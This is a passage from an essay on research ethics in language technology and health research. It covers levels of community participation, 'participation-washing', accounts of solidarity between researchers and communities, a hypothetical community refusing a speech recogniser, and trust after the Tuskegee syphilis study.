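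Dinkar and her co-authors describe a downturn in engagement, and the dates of the studies they list support this. Staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) took part in six of the 23 studies published up to 2022, but in only three of the 51 published since. The main reason seems to be that the field grew while the number of partnerships did not. The researchers who built the early datasets had worked with NGOs, and later researchers could download those datasets without contacting anyone.

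In late 2023, Cunningham and colleagues surveyed 47 people in the United States who worked on language data, and in March 2024 they held a discussion with five of them. In the survey, 28 people said they considered involving people from diverse communities and 19 did not. One respondent had not done so because "data is usually already collected". The survey probably overstates interest in the profession, because considering involvement requires little commitment and the sample came partly from the researchers' own networks. In the discussion, participants said that some projects worked out their standards with the labellers, while on others managers or clients imposed them. About 45 per cent of those surveyed judged labellers partly by how well they followed the guidelines, so a labeller who knows that a rule is wrong for her dialect may get a worse rating for departing from it.

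Recent health projects appear to give participants more say. *Community Health Participatory interventions in the prevention and control of non-communicable diseases*, a 2026 review of programmes in poorer countries hit by crises, classed 12 studies as "collaborate", six as "involve", five as "inform" and three as "empower". However, the reviewers were looking for participatory programmes, and their "collaborate" category includes peer-support groups. Helping to run such a group is a real role, but it doesn't give participants a say in the research.

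### Co-creation for sign-language processing

The most detailed attempt to build such a scale for language technology concerns systems that translate between signed and spoken languages. Lepp, Shterionov and colleagues (2025), in *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation*, define co-creation as a dialogue between users and developers that continues from the first idea to the working product. They draw on CBPR, and also on marketing and on the Scandinavian tradition of designing workplace computers with the workers. They adapted their levels from a general scale of relationships between researchers and society, then applied them to 111 papers:

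| Level | Relationship between hearing researchers and signers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| −1, denigration | Researchers decide without signers, against their interests | 83 |
| 0, neglect | Researchers decide without signers and ignore their interests | 13 |
| 1, learning about | Researchers ask signers' opinions but may disregard them | 13 |
| 2, learning from | Researchers take the opinions seriously but still decide | 2 |
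| 3, learning together | Both sides negotiate the main issues and make most decisions jointly | 0 |
| 4, learning as one | Deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people set up and run the project together | 0 |

Because a single number leaves out a lot, Lepp and colleagues also ask about depth (how much control signers have), breadth (how varied the signers are) and scope (how many stages they take part in). A project that gave one deaf professor a veto at every stage could score well on depth and scope but would have little breadth. They also divide the top level into three. In "learning as one", the groups exchange knowledge, but the hearing researchers may still get most of the benefit. "Growing as one" adds equal working relationships and chances for everyone to advance. In "working as one", signers from across the community share fully in every stage.

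Lepp and colleagues then match these levels to nine principles that Caselli and other NLP researchers proposed, which are separate from the nine principles of CBPR. Caselli's group wanted the field to see language as people instead of as data. One principle is that involving a community is different from scraping its words from the web. To meet it, a project has to reach at least "learning together", because the two sides must agree on what each can expect. Another concerns the line between consent and intrusion, which Lepp and colleagues think developers cross when they build products without signers. Their example is gloves that are supposed to translate signing, which signing communities have not accepted. A principle about funding doesn't fit any level. Joint control needs money for interpreters and signers' time, so it depends on what funders will pay for.

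The scale is useful for planning, but the counts make the field look more hostile than it may be. Of the 83 papers under "denigration", 79 had no direct effect on signers, and many simply compared translation methods on existing data. Ignoring signers in such a paper is a fault, but "denigration" is a strong word for it. The other four are easier to condemn. In one, researchers taught 11 hearing people some American Sign Language signs in a three-hour tutorial, then used recordings of them to develop a system. Lepp and colleagues are also inconsistent about people who only supply data, placing them at level 2 when discussing the principles but at level 0 when sorting the papers. This does not affect their finding that no paper reached joint decision-making.

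The two papers at level 2 involved work with national deaf associations. For one paper, deaf colleagues and community members helped choose which subject the system should translate, advised on grammar and judged the output. To go further, Lepp and colleagues recommend that researchers involve signers before settling on an idea, put deaf researchers in strategic positions and budget for interpreters from the start. They also warn that signing communities are small and that researchers keep asking the same people for help, often without benefiting them.

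### Participation for show

Besides wasting people's time, a low level of participation may help an organisation make its plans look legitimate. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers about bringing people in for this purpose, which they called "participation-washing". One of their examples is from city planning, where some authorities require a workshop with residents before they will approve a project. A developer can hold the workshop, ignore the residents and still get the permit.

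Arnstein had described a similar case in New Haven, where officials wrote a funding proposal and then called a large public meeting to ask for a show of hands on each part, such as who favoured a health clinic. The forum company could do the same by asking its users whether they oppose hate speech and then announcing that users support its rules.

Health programmes can also give participants little say. In *Community participation in malaria control strategy of intersect oral collaboration in Ghana*, 76 per cent of the residents said their participation amounted to reacting to what health planners wanted. One young organiser complained that officials came for support "after they have taken a decision". *The role of community participation in primary health care* found that half of the South African health committee members who dealt with complaints only recorded them and passed them to the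 manager, and that none helped to put things right for the patient.

Sloane and colleagues add that, in AI, many people already help build these systems by labelling pictures, correcting errors or proving to a website that they are human, often without knowing it and without pay. A company could call this participation, but Sloane and colleagues would rather call it work, and they want companies to ask for consent, offer people an alternative and pay them.

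They also argue that consultation fits badly with how technology companies make money. A company profits by selling one product in many places, but a consultation reflects the place where it happened. Labelling rules that speakers in Atlanta helped to write would miss many Kenyan insults, and a company that has already launched in Kenya has little reason to pay for a second consultation. This seems right, and it means that a company should stop claiming to have consulted "the community" when it takes the product to a new one.

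### When less than shared control is enough

Some researchers interviewed by Delgado and colleagues defended limited participation as better than none. One admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of involvement. But a sham consultation can be worse than none, because it wastes participants' time and gives the company a way to answer its critics.

A better defence of consultation is that it sometimes changes the plan. Arnstein gave an example from Denver, where planners assumed that poor residents needed shopping lessons because local stores overcharged them. The residents explained that the same stores gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up new sources of credit instead. Dinkar and colleagues learned a good deal from focus groups with five NGOs that deal with online abuse of women, without having to share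 control of a project. Before answering a hateful post, the NGO workers wanted to know how old it was, how far it had spread and how many followers its author had, since a reply to an old post can bring it new attention. The datasets researchers had been reusing did not contain this information.

In both cases something could still change, and the people asking were willing to change it. A team can make this easier to check by telling participants beforehand which decisions are open and who will make them, and by reporting afterwards what it changed and why. The forum company might say that it will use the software regardless, but has not decided how to treat insults that a group's members use affectionately among themselves. Arnstein would rightly object that this gives the speakers no power, but it does let them refuse to take part, and lets outsiders see whether the company kept its word.

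Delgado and colleagues don't think every participatory project should aim to hand over ownership. One good reason not to is that participants may not want the extra work. Some Model Cities residents were attending three to five meetings a week, and Cooper and colleagues note that repeated rounds of design place heavy demands on communities. But participants should decide for themselves how much to take on, as the Detroit committees did when they left data entry to others.

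Other people's interests can also limit one group's control. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) calls for citizens to have far more power over AI, but accepts that legal accountability and the need for technical oversight may constrain participation in areas such as health care and criminal justice. The forum has to obey the law on threats whatever its users prefer. Speakers of one dialect should not decide alone what counts as abuse of deaf users. A veto for participants who have no mandate, like the members of the border board, would give a few individuals power over neighbours who never chose them.

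Cost is a weaker excuse for denying participants control. Arnstein listed expense, inefficiency and the danger of opportunists taking over among the arguments against community control, and said nobody should take them lightly. She also saw that officials could hand over control without enough money to use it. A company that asked a charity to write its labelling rules without pay would mostly be saving itself money.

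How much a team can reasonably cut back on participation depends on what happens if it gets the decision wrong. If users dislike the wording of a notice, the company can change it the next day, so a quick consultation is enough. A mistaken labelling rule does more damage, but the company can correct it and restore the posts, as long as someone outside the company can force it to review the rule. Once a group's voice recordings are published, nobody can recall the copies, so the speakers need the power to refuse. A team that lacks the resources to negotiate with them should not publish the recordings.

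## Solidarity between researchers and communities

The power to refuse protects speakers from a bad project, but it gives researchers no reason to care whether a project benefits them. Some bioethicists, who study the ethics of medicine and medical research, therefore think that engagement should also build solidarity. Roughly, people show solidarity when they recognise their connection with others and take on burdens to support them. Some people object to the word. Dawson and Jennings (2012), in *The Place of Solidarity in Public Health Ethics*, recount that a North Carolina task force dropped it from guidelines for an influenza pandemic as "too politically charged", because some members associated it with trade unions and socialism.

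### Four accounts of solidarity

*Solidarity*, a 2011 Nuffield Council on Bioethics report by Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx, defines solidarity as a shared practice in which people commit themselves to carrying costs to help others. These costs may be financial, social or emotional, and they may be small. For example, a traveller about to miss a connecting flight might lend her phone to a stranger in the next seat who is about to miss it too. She helps because they are alike in the way that matters at that moment, whatever else they do or don't have in common. Prainsack and Buyx add two levels above such personal acts. Helping can become normal conduct in a group, as when patients with the same disease share information and raise money for research, and it can become law, as with taxes that pay for health care.

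Angus Dawson and Bruce Jennings think Prainsack and Buyx's account of solidarity starts in the wrong place. Prainsack and Buyx give bone marrow donation as an example of solidarity between individuals, and Dawson and Jennings ask why they don't simply call it altruism. For Dawson and Jennings, solidarity begins when someone publicly stands up beside another person or group to put right a disadvantage or an injustice. This may involve sacrifice, but it need not. A linguist who complains to a hospital on behalf of patients whose dialect the staff misunderstand is standing up *for* them. If she works with the patients as equals and lets their perspective change hers, she is standing up *with* them. Standing up *as* them means identifying with them so closely that she treats the problem as her own, although she may still disagree with them. *Solidarity and care as relational practices*, a later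 article by Jennings, presents these as stages through which a person's moral outlook develops.

Tosam and colleagues, in *Global health inequalities and the need for solidarity* (2018), start from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are by nature interdependent. On this view, solidarity is reciprocal. People acknowledge what they share, including their vulnerability, and stand up for and with one another so that all can flourish. This solidarity can extend to people who live far apart, since a policy adopted in one country can affect people's health in another. But people can also mistreat those they depend on. *Rethinking solidarity towards equity in global health* points out that the Atlantic slave trade also required an interconnected world, and argues that such connections need an ethical framework.

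The political philosopher Carol Gould models solidarity on social movements. She sees it mainly as joint action against structural injustice, meaning domination or oppression that institutions and social rules maintain. She criticises Prainsack and Buyx for treating such injustice as the background to helping rather than its target. A volunteer who interprets for hospital patients every Tuesday would satisfy their definition. Gould would probably also want the volunteer to ask why the hospital employs no interpreters, and to join the patients in doing something about it.

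Pratt and colleagues draw on all four accounts to argue for solidarity in health research, and suggest that the features several accounts share have the strongest support. This is sensible, but the accounts are less independent than they look. A passage about interdependent health that Pratt and colleagues quote from Tosam's paper also appears word for word in Dawson and Jennings's article, published six years earlier. Two of the main things Pratt and colleagues ask of researchers, deference and deliberation, come mostly from Gould.

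The accounts also differ on whether solidarity requires sacrifice. Dawson and Jennings are right that an act can express solidarity without it. But sacrifice is a better test for judging institutions, because kind words require none. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It distributed fewer than half of them, according to Ndu, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *Instituting solidarity*. World leaders had often appealed to solidarity, but Nouvet, Ndu and colleagues (2026), in *Meanings and practices of solidarity in global health*, write that hoarding and nationalism prevailed.

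### Charity, empathy and advocacy

In charity, someone better off gives to someone who has no claim to the gift, whereas solidarity requires the two to be equals, at least in the respect that matters. A speech researcher who donates to a migrant workers' clinic is being charitable. If she shares the workers' frustration when a telephone system can't understand them, she feels empathy, which may move her to act but isn't itself an action. If she pays them properly for their recordings, she has made a fair exchange. These are all good, but none of them commits her to supporting the workers when it becomes inconvenient.

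Advocacy is hard to separate from solidarity, because both involve standing up for people. But a researcher can advocate for workers without asking what they want. She might campaign for a speech recogniser that handles their dialect when they would rather have a human interpreter. Her advocacy comes closer to solidarity when the workers can correct her and she changes the campaign in response.

Interdependence is a firmer basis for solidarity between a salaried academic and a migrant farm worker than a sense of shared vulnerability. Prainsack and Buyx concede that a person would never recognise some vulnerabilities as potentially her own, and the risk of deportation may be one of them. But the researcher's dataset, and perhaps her next job, depends on the workers' voices, and the services they can use by telephone may come to depend on what she builds.

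### The argument for building solidarity through engagement

Researchers already engage with communities for several reasons, such as to recruit participants, to show respect or to make up for past injustice. Pratt and colleagues want to add solidarity to these aims. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Solidarity rests on moral imagination (the ability to see a situation from someone else's point of view), recognition of others as equals whose lives are bound up with one's own, understanding and empathy.
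2. These grow when people meet repeatedly over a long period.
3. Community engagement brings researchers and community members together in this way.
4. Engagement can therefore build solidarity between them.
5. Building solidarity should therefore be one of the aims of engagement.

The claim that solidarity rests on empathy and understanding is plausible, but it has exceptions. Prainsack and Buyx hold that empathy may lead to solidarity but is not essential to it. A worker may join a strike for colleagues she dislikes because she expects the employer to cut her own pay next. Understanding people also doesn't guarantee solidarity with them, since a landlord can understand his tenants' fears and exploit them when he raises the rent.

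Pratt and colleagues use the advisory board on the Thai-Myanmar border to show that contact has the effect they describe. Two researchers at a time coordinated the board, and they saw its members every few weeks for ten years, at lunches, tea breaks and weekend training sessions as well as for formal business. Other researchers came to present their studies. Pratt and colleagues infer that the researchers "would have learned more" about life on the border, and the members more about the researchers. They are probably right, and two of the three authors have long experience of such work. But the example shows only that people had the opportunity to learn, not that the researchers understood more after ten years or acted differently.

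Long contact can also mislead researchers. The board members relied on the research unit for health care, which gave them a reason to agree with the researchers. A researcher who hears mostly agreement for ten years may become more confident without becoming better informed. Researchers' actions would be more convincing evidence. Someone could check whether those with long contact dropped studies, shared budgets or changed their questions more often than newcomers did.

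Some engagement makes relations worse. *Intersectionality and Community Engagement* (Sariola, 2020), one of several published replies to Pratt and colleagues, draws on Sariola's own studies of international research. She found that engagement can harm vulnerable people or pressure them into joining studies, because researchers have more power than they do and often spend too little time on it. For instance, a public meeting about HIV could reveal to a man's neighbours that he is gay. Sariola also doubts that participants feel solidarity towards researchers. That seems right, although someone may well join a trial out of solidarity with other patients. Engagement can most plausibly build researchers' willingness to take on burdens for the community.

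Solidarity between researchers and communities may depend on conditions that engagement cannot create. The commentators Jennings and Jayaram argued that it needs foundations, such as an existing ethos of solidarity, supportive funders and a community that knows its interests and can press for them. Pratt, Cheah and Marsh strongly agree in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*. This weakens their argument more than they acknowledge, because if engagement works only where people already have some solidarity and organisation, the communities most in need of it may benefit least.

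The step from saying that engagement can promote solidarity to saying that it should has the least support, and Pratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not justified it philosophically. Engagement can also advance a researcher's career, but that doesn't make career advancement one of its ethical aims. Sariola warns that if solidarity became an obligation, research without engagement would start to look unethical. That would be a mistake, because a statistician who uses old hospital records to find out whether a drug causes strokes could save many lives without ever meeting a patient.

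It is easier to defend a narrower duty, which applies when a research programme works among poor people for decades, needs their cooperation, and has money and influence that they lack. Such a programme already affects their lives whether or not its staff think about solidarity, so the staff ought to use some of that influence on the community's behalf. They will need regular contact with the community to find out how. This duty also suggests an answer to the philosopher Sally Scholz, who asked Pratt and colleagues what the relationship is for. They admitted that they had not answered her question. They had been thinking mainly of reducing differences in health, and the commentaries persuaded them to consider differences in power as well.

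### What researchers would have to do

Pratt and colleagues want researchers and community members to spend time together outside discussions of study protocols. In Kilifi, research staff go to local weddings and funerals. Community representatives could also spend time at a research institute, and researchers could join a local organisation and use their skills there. In much existing engagement, researchers only call a meeting, present a study and collect comments.

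The researcher Novelli went much further. He spent four years studying a public service union in Cali, Colombia, that was resisting the privatisation of water, electricity and telecommunications. He worked full time in its human rights department, translating documents and helping to organise delegations. Few scientists could do this, and Pratt and colleagues do not expect it of everyone. They think an outsider might have to work within a community for 25 years or more before she could stand up *as* one of its members.

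They also want researchers and community members to decide together what research to do through deliberation, giving reasons and responding to one another's. This takes preparation when the participants differ in power and background. In Kilifi, discussions of research policy included small groups for people such as younger women or village leaders. Whoever runs a meeting should also point out words that people may understand differently, such as "open" in language technology. To a researcher, open data are data that anyone may download, but a speaker may take the word as a promise that she can see what happens to her recordings.

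Finally, researchers should learn how institutions and history have shaped people's health and their experience of research. Pratt and colleagues call this social critique. A speech researcher might discover that older people go quiet when she asks them to speak dialect because their teachers punished them for speaking it. She could then stop describing their reluctance as a recruitment problem.

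In 2024 and 2025, Ndu and colleagues interviewed 13 leaders of health research institutes, seven of them based in low- and middle-income countries. The leaders thought that solidarity required real results, long relationships, less hierarchy, a fair division of burdens and benefits, and careful listening. One feared that it was becoming a "token", with many commitments and little action. The interviewers deliberately gave no definition of solidarity, and the leaders often used the word to mean collaboration or partnership. Using the word this loosely makes it hard to hold anyone to a promise of solidarity.

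### How far researchers should defer

Deference means giving the people affected a major say in what they need and how they want to be helped. It works better for questions about a community's aims than for questions of fact. Deferring to the Nigerian women who thought the tenofovir study pill protected them would not have helped them, but they knew better than the researchers whether they could manage with only male condoms.

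According to Gould, people who carry out an activity together have an equal right to decide its direction, while people whom an institution affects from a distance have a right to substantial input but not to an equal vote. Pratt and colleagues think that community members in global health research are usually in the second group. But community organisations that are partners in a study, and local people who work on it as researchers, should have an equal say.

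People with more at stake in a project should have more influence over it. In a study of maternal and child health, for example, women of childbearing age and their partners should take part in decisions, while it may be enough to consult older women and single men. Under the same principle, patients with strong dialects would have more influence over a clinic's speech recogniser than residents who never use the clinic.

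The weakness of this scheme is that researchers largely decide who counts as a partner. Community members gain an equal say only if researchers share the work of planning and running the study with them. Otherwise the community is only "affected" and can claim only input, so researchers owe a community less when they share less of the work with it.

Language data show why the line is hard to draw. People who make recordings for a speech recogniser supply its training data, so they help to make it. That looks like a common activity, and a reason to give them an equal say. The same reasoning would support an equal say for trial participants, whose bodies supply the results. Pratt and colleagues may therefore have set the usual level of influence too low.

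### Cost, distance and other objections

Attending weddings, sharing meals and holding long discussions take time that researchers could spend on research. Pratt and colleagues reply that closer relationships can make studies more relevant, that engagement should not crowd out other essential work, and that funders should pay for it. This is reasonable for a programme that will stay for years, but less persuasive for a two-year project whose staff will leave soon after getting to know people.

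Because delay can kill people in an epidemic, Wright and Sheather, in *The Role of Solidarity in Research in Global Health Emergencies*, accept that researchers will not have an advisory board ready and may have to work through existing networks, such as associations of market women or bicycle couriers. Researchers should communicate clearly from the first day and change the study as they learn. Wright and Sheather ask whether engagement is "good enough", weighing its faults against the harm of not doing the research. Sometimes it will not be, and the study should not go ahead. This standard is also useful outside emergencies, provided that researchers don't treat ordinary deadlines as emergencies.

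Some of the recommendations may be impossible to follow in some places. On the Thai-Myanmar border, for example, there was no mechanism for electing representatives. Pratt and colleagues suggest improving existing arrangements step by step and borrowing methods from teams that have succeeded. They accept that some obstacles will remain.

Closeness to a community may also make researchers less independent. Pratt and colleagues acknowledge a tension between doing science and strengthening solidarity, but mainly discuss it as a competition for time and money. Bias is a more serious worry, because someone who has worked full time for a campaign may hesitate to publish evidence that it failed. One answer is to let solidarity influence which questions researchers ask and how they treat people, but not the results. Researchers can publish their analysis plan before seeing the data, and a colleague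 with no ties to the community can check the findings. For a speech recogniser, that colleague could choose the test recordings.

Solidarity can also conflict with other aims of engagement. A team that wants quick local approval will look for influential leaders, while solidarity favours spending time with ordinary and marginalised people. Pratt and colleagues reply that a project gains legitimacy by discussing disagreements with everyone whose interests are at stake. That may be true, but a chief the team bypassed could still block the study.

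The original proposal was for representatives to match the community's demographics. Commentators pointed out that groups of representatives are usually too small for this, so the revised proposal is for representatives who together hold the range of important views. Under this proposal, researchers could identify those views themselves, which gives them back some of the control that solidarity was supposed to reduce.

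The hardest objection to answer is that engagement can only partly address imbalances of power. Two of the commentators, Amrita Daftary and A. M. Viens, argued this, adding that poorer countries also need their own research capacity, stronger health systems, and a share of the funding and decisions. Pratt and colleagues partly agree, but still expect engagement to help. Scholz proposed that solidarity should aim to share risk fairly, so that nobody bears enough of it to become vulnerable. Pratt and colleagues accept fair risk-sharing, but not as the main goal. Sharing risk fairly is a demanding standard because community members may risk their safety or reputation by working with researchers, who mostly risk their time.

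### What a language researcher would have to give up

Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024), in *Language Technologies as if People Mattered*, make a related case to people who build language technology, though they write more about attention and deference than about solidarity. They argue that problems such as language loss and accent discrimination have no quick technical solution, so researchers should keep working on them slowly, together with linguists, lawyers, teachers and the speakers themselves. Speakers are experts in their own languages and should have authority over how others use those languages. Markl and colleagues expect such work to involve disagreement and discomfort, and present it as an ideal that projects will not always reach.

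History explains some of the discomfort. Te Hiku, a Māori media company in New Zealand, collected transcribed recordings of Māori speech and resisted requests from outside developers to buy or license them. One employee said that "they" had beaten the language out of Māori grandparents and now wanted to sell it back as a service. A researcher who arrived with a consent form and good intentions might find this unfair to her. Solidarity would mean accepting that her good intentions are not enough.

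Researchers who work slowly are at a disadvantage in a field that rewards speed. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who bring participants into machine-learning projects. Several had trouble persuading data scientists to spend time on relationships. One said her colleagues found this work frustrating because it left less time for the technical questions they enjoyed. Academic reviewers rarely gave credit for the number or variety of participants. Other researchers had recognised these projects as collaborative, so the pressure is probably worse elsewhere.

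The most likely drawback of solidarity with a community is that researchers publish more slowly. Suppose a doctoral student spends the first of her three years getting to know the speakers of a dialect. She may finish with two papers, while a student who downloaded a dataset has five. Her work might give the dialect's speakers a much better speech recogniser, but a hiring committee that counts papers will not take that into account.

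Researchers sacrifice more when they give up a dataset, because they gain reputation when others download and cite their data. A student who leaves the recordings under the speakers' control loses some of that credit, and her recogniser may get worse if a third of the speakers later withdraw. She loses the most if she abandons a task on which she has already spent years. The speakers may still have more to lose, because they cannot change their voices if someone uses the recordings to imitate them, whereas a student can usually recover from a delayed paper.

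A professor with a permanent post can bear these burdens far more easily than a student can. Senior researchers should not receive praise for solidarity while their juniors bear the burdens. At Prainsack and Buyx's legal level, universities can count time spent with a community as research work, and funders can write longer schedules into their contracts. Pratt and colleagues conceded that they had overlooked funders, and that merely requiring applicants to have an engagement strategy would not create solidarity.

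### When a community wants no system

A hypothetical researcher has a three-year grant to build a speech recogniser for a language with 4,000 speakers. She spends a year visiting them, eating with them and recording their stories. Then her partners, a council of elders and a women's group, ask her not to build the recogniser. They fear the police will use it to search phone calls, and some elders believe a story should be heard only on the occasion for which it is told.

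Published examples of a team stopping for such a reason are hard to find, perhaps because an abandoned system seldom leads to a paper. Delgado and colleagues found that participants in AI projects seldom have that choice. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe one way the choice can disappear. Several of their interviewees began by demonstrating a model because people found it hard to discuss machine learning in the abstract, but a demonstration can make a system seem inevitable before anyone has asked whether to build it. Researchers could show people a recogniser's mistakes and misuses as well as its successes, and state in writing at the start that participants may say no.

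The accounts of solidarity give different answers. Prainsack and Buyx would probably count stopping as solidarity, since the researcher would bear a real cost to help others, but their definition does not settle whether she owes it. If she only stands up *for* the speakers, she might build the recogniser against their wishes, sincerely believing that it will save their language. Standing up *with* them rules this out, because going ahead would mean treating her own judgement as final. On Gould's view, the speakers are entitled to a substantial say, and to an equal one if their recordings make them partners. An equal say is not a veto, but neither partner can carry on a joint project alone. Markl and colleagues give the most direct answer, which is that language communities can decide "whether and how" anyone uses their languages in technology if they lead the work.

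A researcher may have a good argument for building language technology that her community partners do not want. Organisers of a 2019 UNESCO conference predicted that languages without such technology would be used less and less. Markl and colleagues distrust these predictions, because technology can harm a small language as well as help it. The researcher can share the argument with her partners, who may not have considered it, but she should not use it to overrule them if they still say no.

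She should find out exactly what her partners are refusing. Te Hiku turned outside developers away and then trained its own speech recogniser to transcribe its Māori radio archive. Her partners may likewise object to her university's control of the system rather than to the system itself. Or they may accept a tool that works only on one computer in the village school, which would be of little use to the police.

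Other speakers may disagree with the council. Suppose a man who has lost the use of his hands wants to dictate letters in his own language. He has more at stake than almost anyone, so Pratt and colleagues' rule would give him more influence, and a majority that can type should not simply decide for him. The researcher might build him a private tool from his own recordings, if she can do so without using the stories that others have withdrawn. She should discuss this with her partners first, because a secret exception would destroy the relationship.

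Refusing also may not prevent someone else from building a recogniser. According to Markl and colleagues, OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on more than a thousand hours of Māori speech without meaningful engagement with Māori people. The possibility that someone else will build one is a poor excuse for ignoring the people who trusted her, but they still need to know about it, because they might prefer a system they control to one a company makes from whatever it finds online.

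If the answer is still no, she should stop, return or delete the recordings as the speakers wish, and ask whether they want help with anything else, such as printing a collection of stories or opposing police surveillance. Her funder may demand its money back, because she promised a recogniser. Funders could avoid this by paying for the first year separately and accepting that a well-explained decision not to build the tool is a proper result.

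## Trust and trustworthiness

Trusting someone means relying on their goodwill and competence, and a trustworthy person deserves that reliance. People don't always trust those who deserve it. A speaker may refuse to record for a careful team because a careless one once lost his data, while his neighbour may give hours of speech to a company that will misuse it. Trustworthiness also takes more than goodwill, so a kind student who keeps recordings on an unprotected laptop is not trustworthy with them. Researchers give a community good reason to trust them when they stop a project at its request, but most teams ask for trust long before they have had to do anything so difficult.

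### The men who trusted their doctors

In 1932 the United States Public Health Service began following 399 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the disease untreated. Doctors told the men that they had "bad blood" and offered them free medical care, hot meals and burial payments. *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2016) describes a letter urging the men to come for a "last chance" examination that was actually a painful spinal tap for research. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, but the doctors withheld it and discouraged the men from consulting anyone else. The study continued until a journalist exposed it in 1972. By then 28 men had died directly of syphilis, 40 wives had caught it and 19 children had been born with it, according to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005).

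The men's trust made this possible. If they had been more suspicious, they might have gone to another doctor and received penicillin. A campaign to build trust in the Public Health Service would have helped keep them in the study. *Medical Mistrust*, a review of how researchers use that term, reports that some see mistrust as a form of self-preservation for minority groups. Mistrust can also harm people when it keeps them from seeing a good doctor.

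In *Mistrust among Minorities and the Trustworthiness of Medicine*, Wynia and Gamble (2006) argue that the medical profession should try to become trustworthy instead of trying to make minorities more trusting. A language technology company could easily do the opposite by hiring a popular local radio presenter to ask for recordings, putting a university's logo on the consent form and rewriting the form in a friendlier style. If the company still kept the right to sell the recordings to anyone, it would only be persuading more people to accept the same risk.

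### Trust in 11 long-running partnerships

*A realist evaluation of community-based participatory research* (Jagosh, Bush and colleagues, 2015) is the most detailed study of how trust develops in CBPR. It is based on interviews with 14 academics and 10 community members from 11 partnerships in the United States and Canada. Researchers use realist evaluation to find out what works, for whom and in what circumstances, instead of calculating one average effect. They divide each episode into a context, a mechanism and an outcome. The mechanism is how people respond to what a project offers them. For example, if people decide after a meeting that the researcher is honest, the mechanism is that decision, not the meeting itself.

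In one episode, a young doctor still in training went to the meetings of a community group that had never worked with the researchers. She told the members, "I don't have anything and I don't know anything." She kept coming for three years, and the members came to trust her because they saw her give her time. Once she was ready to start work, the group sent her to a sister agency concerned with asthma, whose director welcomed her after just one phone call.

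That outcome then became the context for the next episode. The agency's staff had never met the doctor, but they started with some trust in her because they trusted the person who had called. Jagosh and colleagues call this trust by proxy and the chain of episodes a ripple effect. Trust can therefore be a starting condition, a mechanism or a result, depending on its place in the chain.

The partners described some large knock-on effects. One partnership worked on cancer among women in a community where people avoided even saying the word "cancer". A community partner said women now came up to her in public and asked her to book them a mammogram. When men began asking for help too, the partnership became a non-profit organisation. Another partnership persuaded a state health department to change how it paid for cancer screening, and the department had to apply the new rule to everyone.

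This work could continue without everyone's trust. At an advisory board meeting of the cancer partnership, one person called an academic just another white researcher who had come to rearrange people's furniture, and later tried to get the academic fired. The rest of the board defended the academic. In the academic's view, they did so because they cared a great deal about preventing cancer, not because they were especially fond of researchers.

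Jagosh and colleagues conclude that trust is the foundation of lasting partnerships, but their sample cannot show this. Of the 23 partnerships they approached, three were no longer active, seven did not reply and two declined. The people best placed to describe how trust breaks down were probably in those 12, and Jagosh and colleagues acknowledge that they can draw no conclusions about them. The academics also recommended which community members to interview, and few would have suggested someone they were on bad terms with. Success may lead to trust at least as often as the reverse, because people tend to think well of partners they have succeeded with.

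### Earned scepticism

An academic in the same study compared two communities. Members of one had dealt with researchers before and arrived with "an earned scepticism". They negotiated hard, which the academic thought was one reason the partnership became so strong. Members of the other had no bad experiences and were delighted to meet the researchers. The academic worried that "they could easily be taken advantage of by people who don't really care".

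Nobody reported that this had happened, and the study gives only the academic's side of the comparison, so it illustrates a risk without proving it. But the reasoning is sound, because sceptical partners ask who controls the budget and what happens to the data, and the answers commit researchers to terms they might otherwise neglect. If nobody asks these questions, the team should raise them itself. It could tell an enthusiastic village that researchers on other projects have taken recordings and never come back, and suggest that the village ask a lawyer or a neighbouring community to read the agreement.

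Jagosh and colleagues also borrow a distinction between voluntary trust, which grows out of a close relationship, and involuntary trust, which people give because they depend on someone, as a very ill patient depends on a doctor. In a third kind, people trust because they don't realise there is an alternative. A patient whose only clinic records every consultation for a speech recogniser may sign the consent form for either of the last two reasons, so her signature is poor evidence that she thinks well of the team.

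### Does past abuse explain low participation?

Minority patients are under-represented in much American health research. A common explanation is that the Tuskegee syphilis study and similar abuses made them unwilling to take part. This sounds respectful because it places the blame on past researchers, but it also implies that today's researchers have asked minority patients to take part and been refused.

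Alsan and Wanamaker made the best-known attempt to measure the damage from the Tuskegee news. They combined three comparisons among people aged 45 to 74: before and after the news broke in 1972, Black men against white men or Black women, and people near Tuskegee against people far away. Comparing only Black men's health before and after the news would not have been enough, because hospitals were desegregating and public health insurance was expanding in the same period. They expected the strongest reaction from those who lived closest to Tuskegee and most resembled the victims.

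For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee (a typical difference in distance), older Black men saw a doctor 1.29 fewer times a year relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer times relative to Black women. This was a fall of 20 to 30 per cent from their earlier average. Their death rate rose by roughly 4 per cent relative to white men and 7 per cent relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that the news cut Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

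Other researchers dispute these figures. The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*, a commentary on the 2016 paper, points out that something else may have happened in the American South-East around 1972. The survey Alsan and Wanamaker used asked about trust in doctors only in 1998, so they could not show that trust fell after the news. The effect also appears only in men, which is odd because Black women knew about Tuskegee too. Alsan and Wanamaker respond that men identified more closely with the victims. They also repeated the analysis with other places substituted for Tuskegee, and their original estimates were larger than 92 to 98 per cent of the results. A later reanalysis, *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, rejects their assumptions and methods and finds no credible evidence that the study's disclosure raised Black men's mortality. The dispute is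 unresolved, so it would be misleading to quote the 1.4 years as an established fact.

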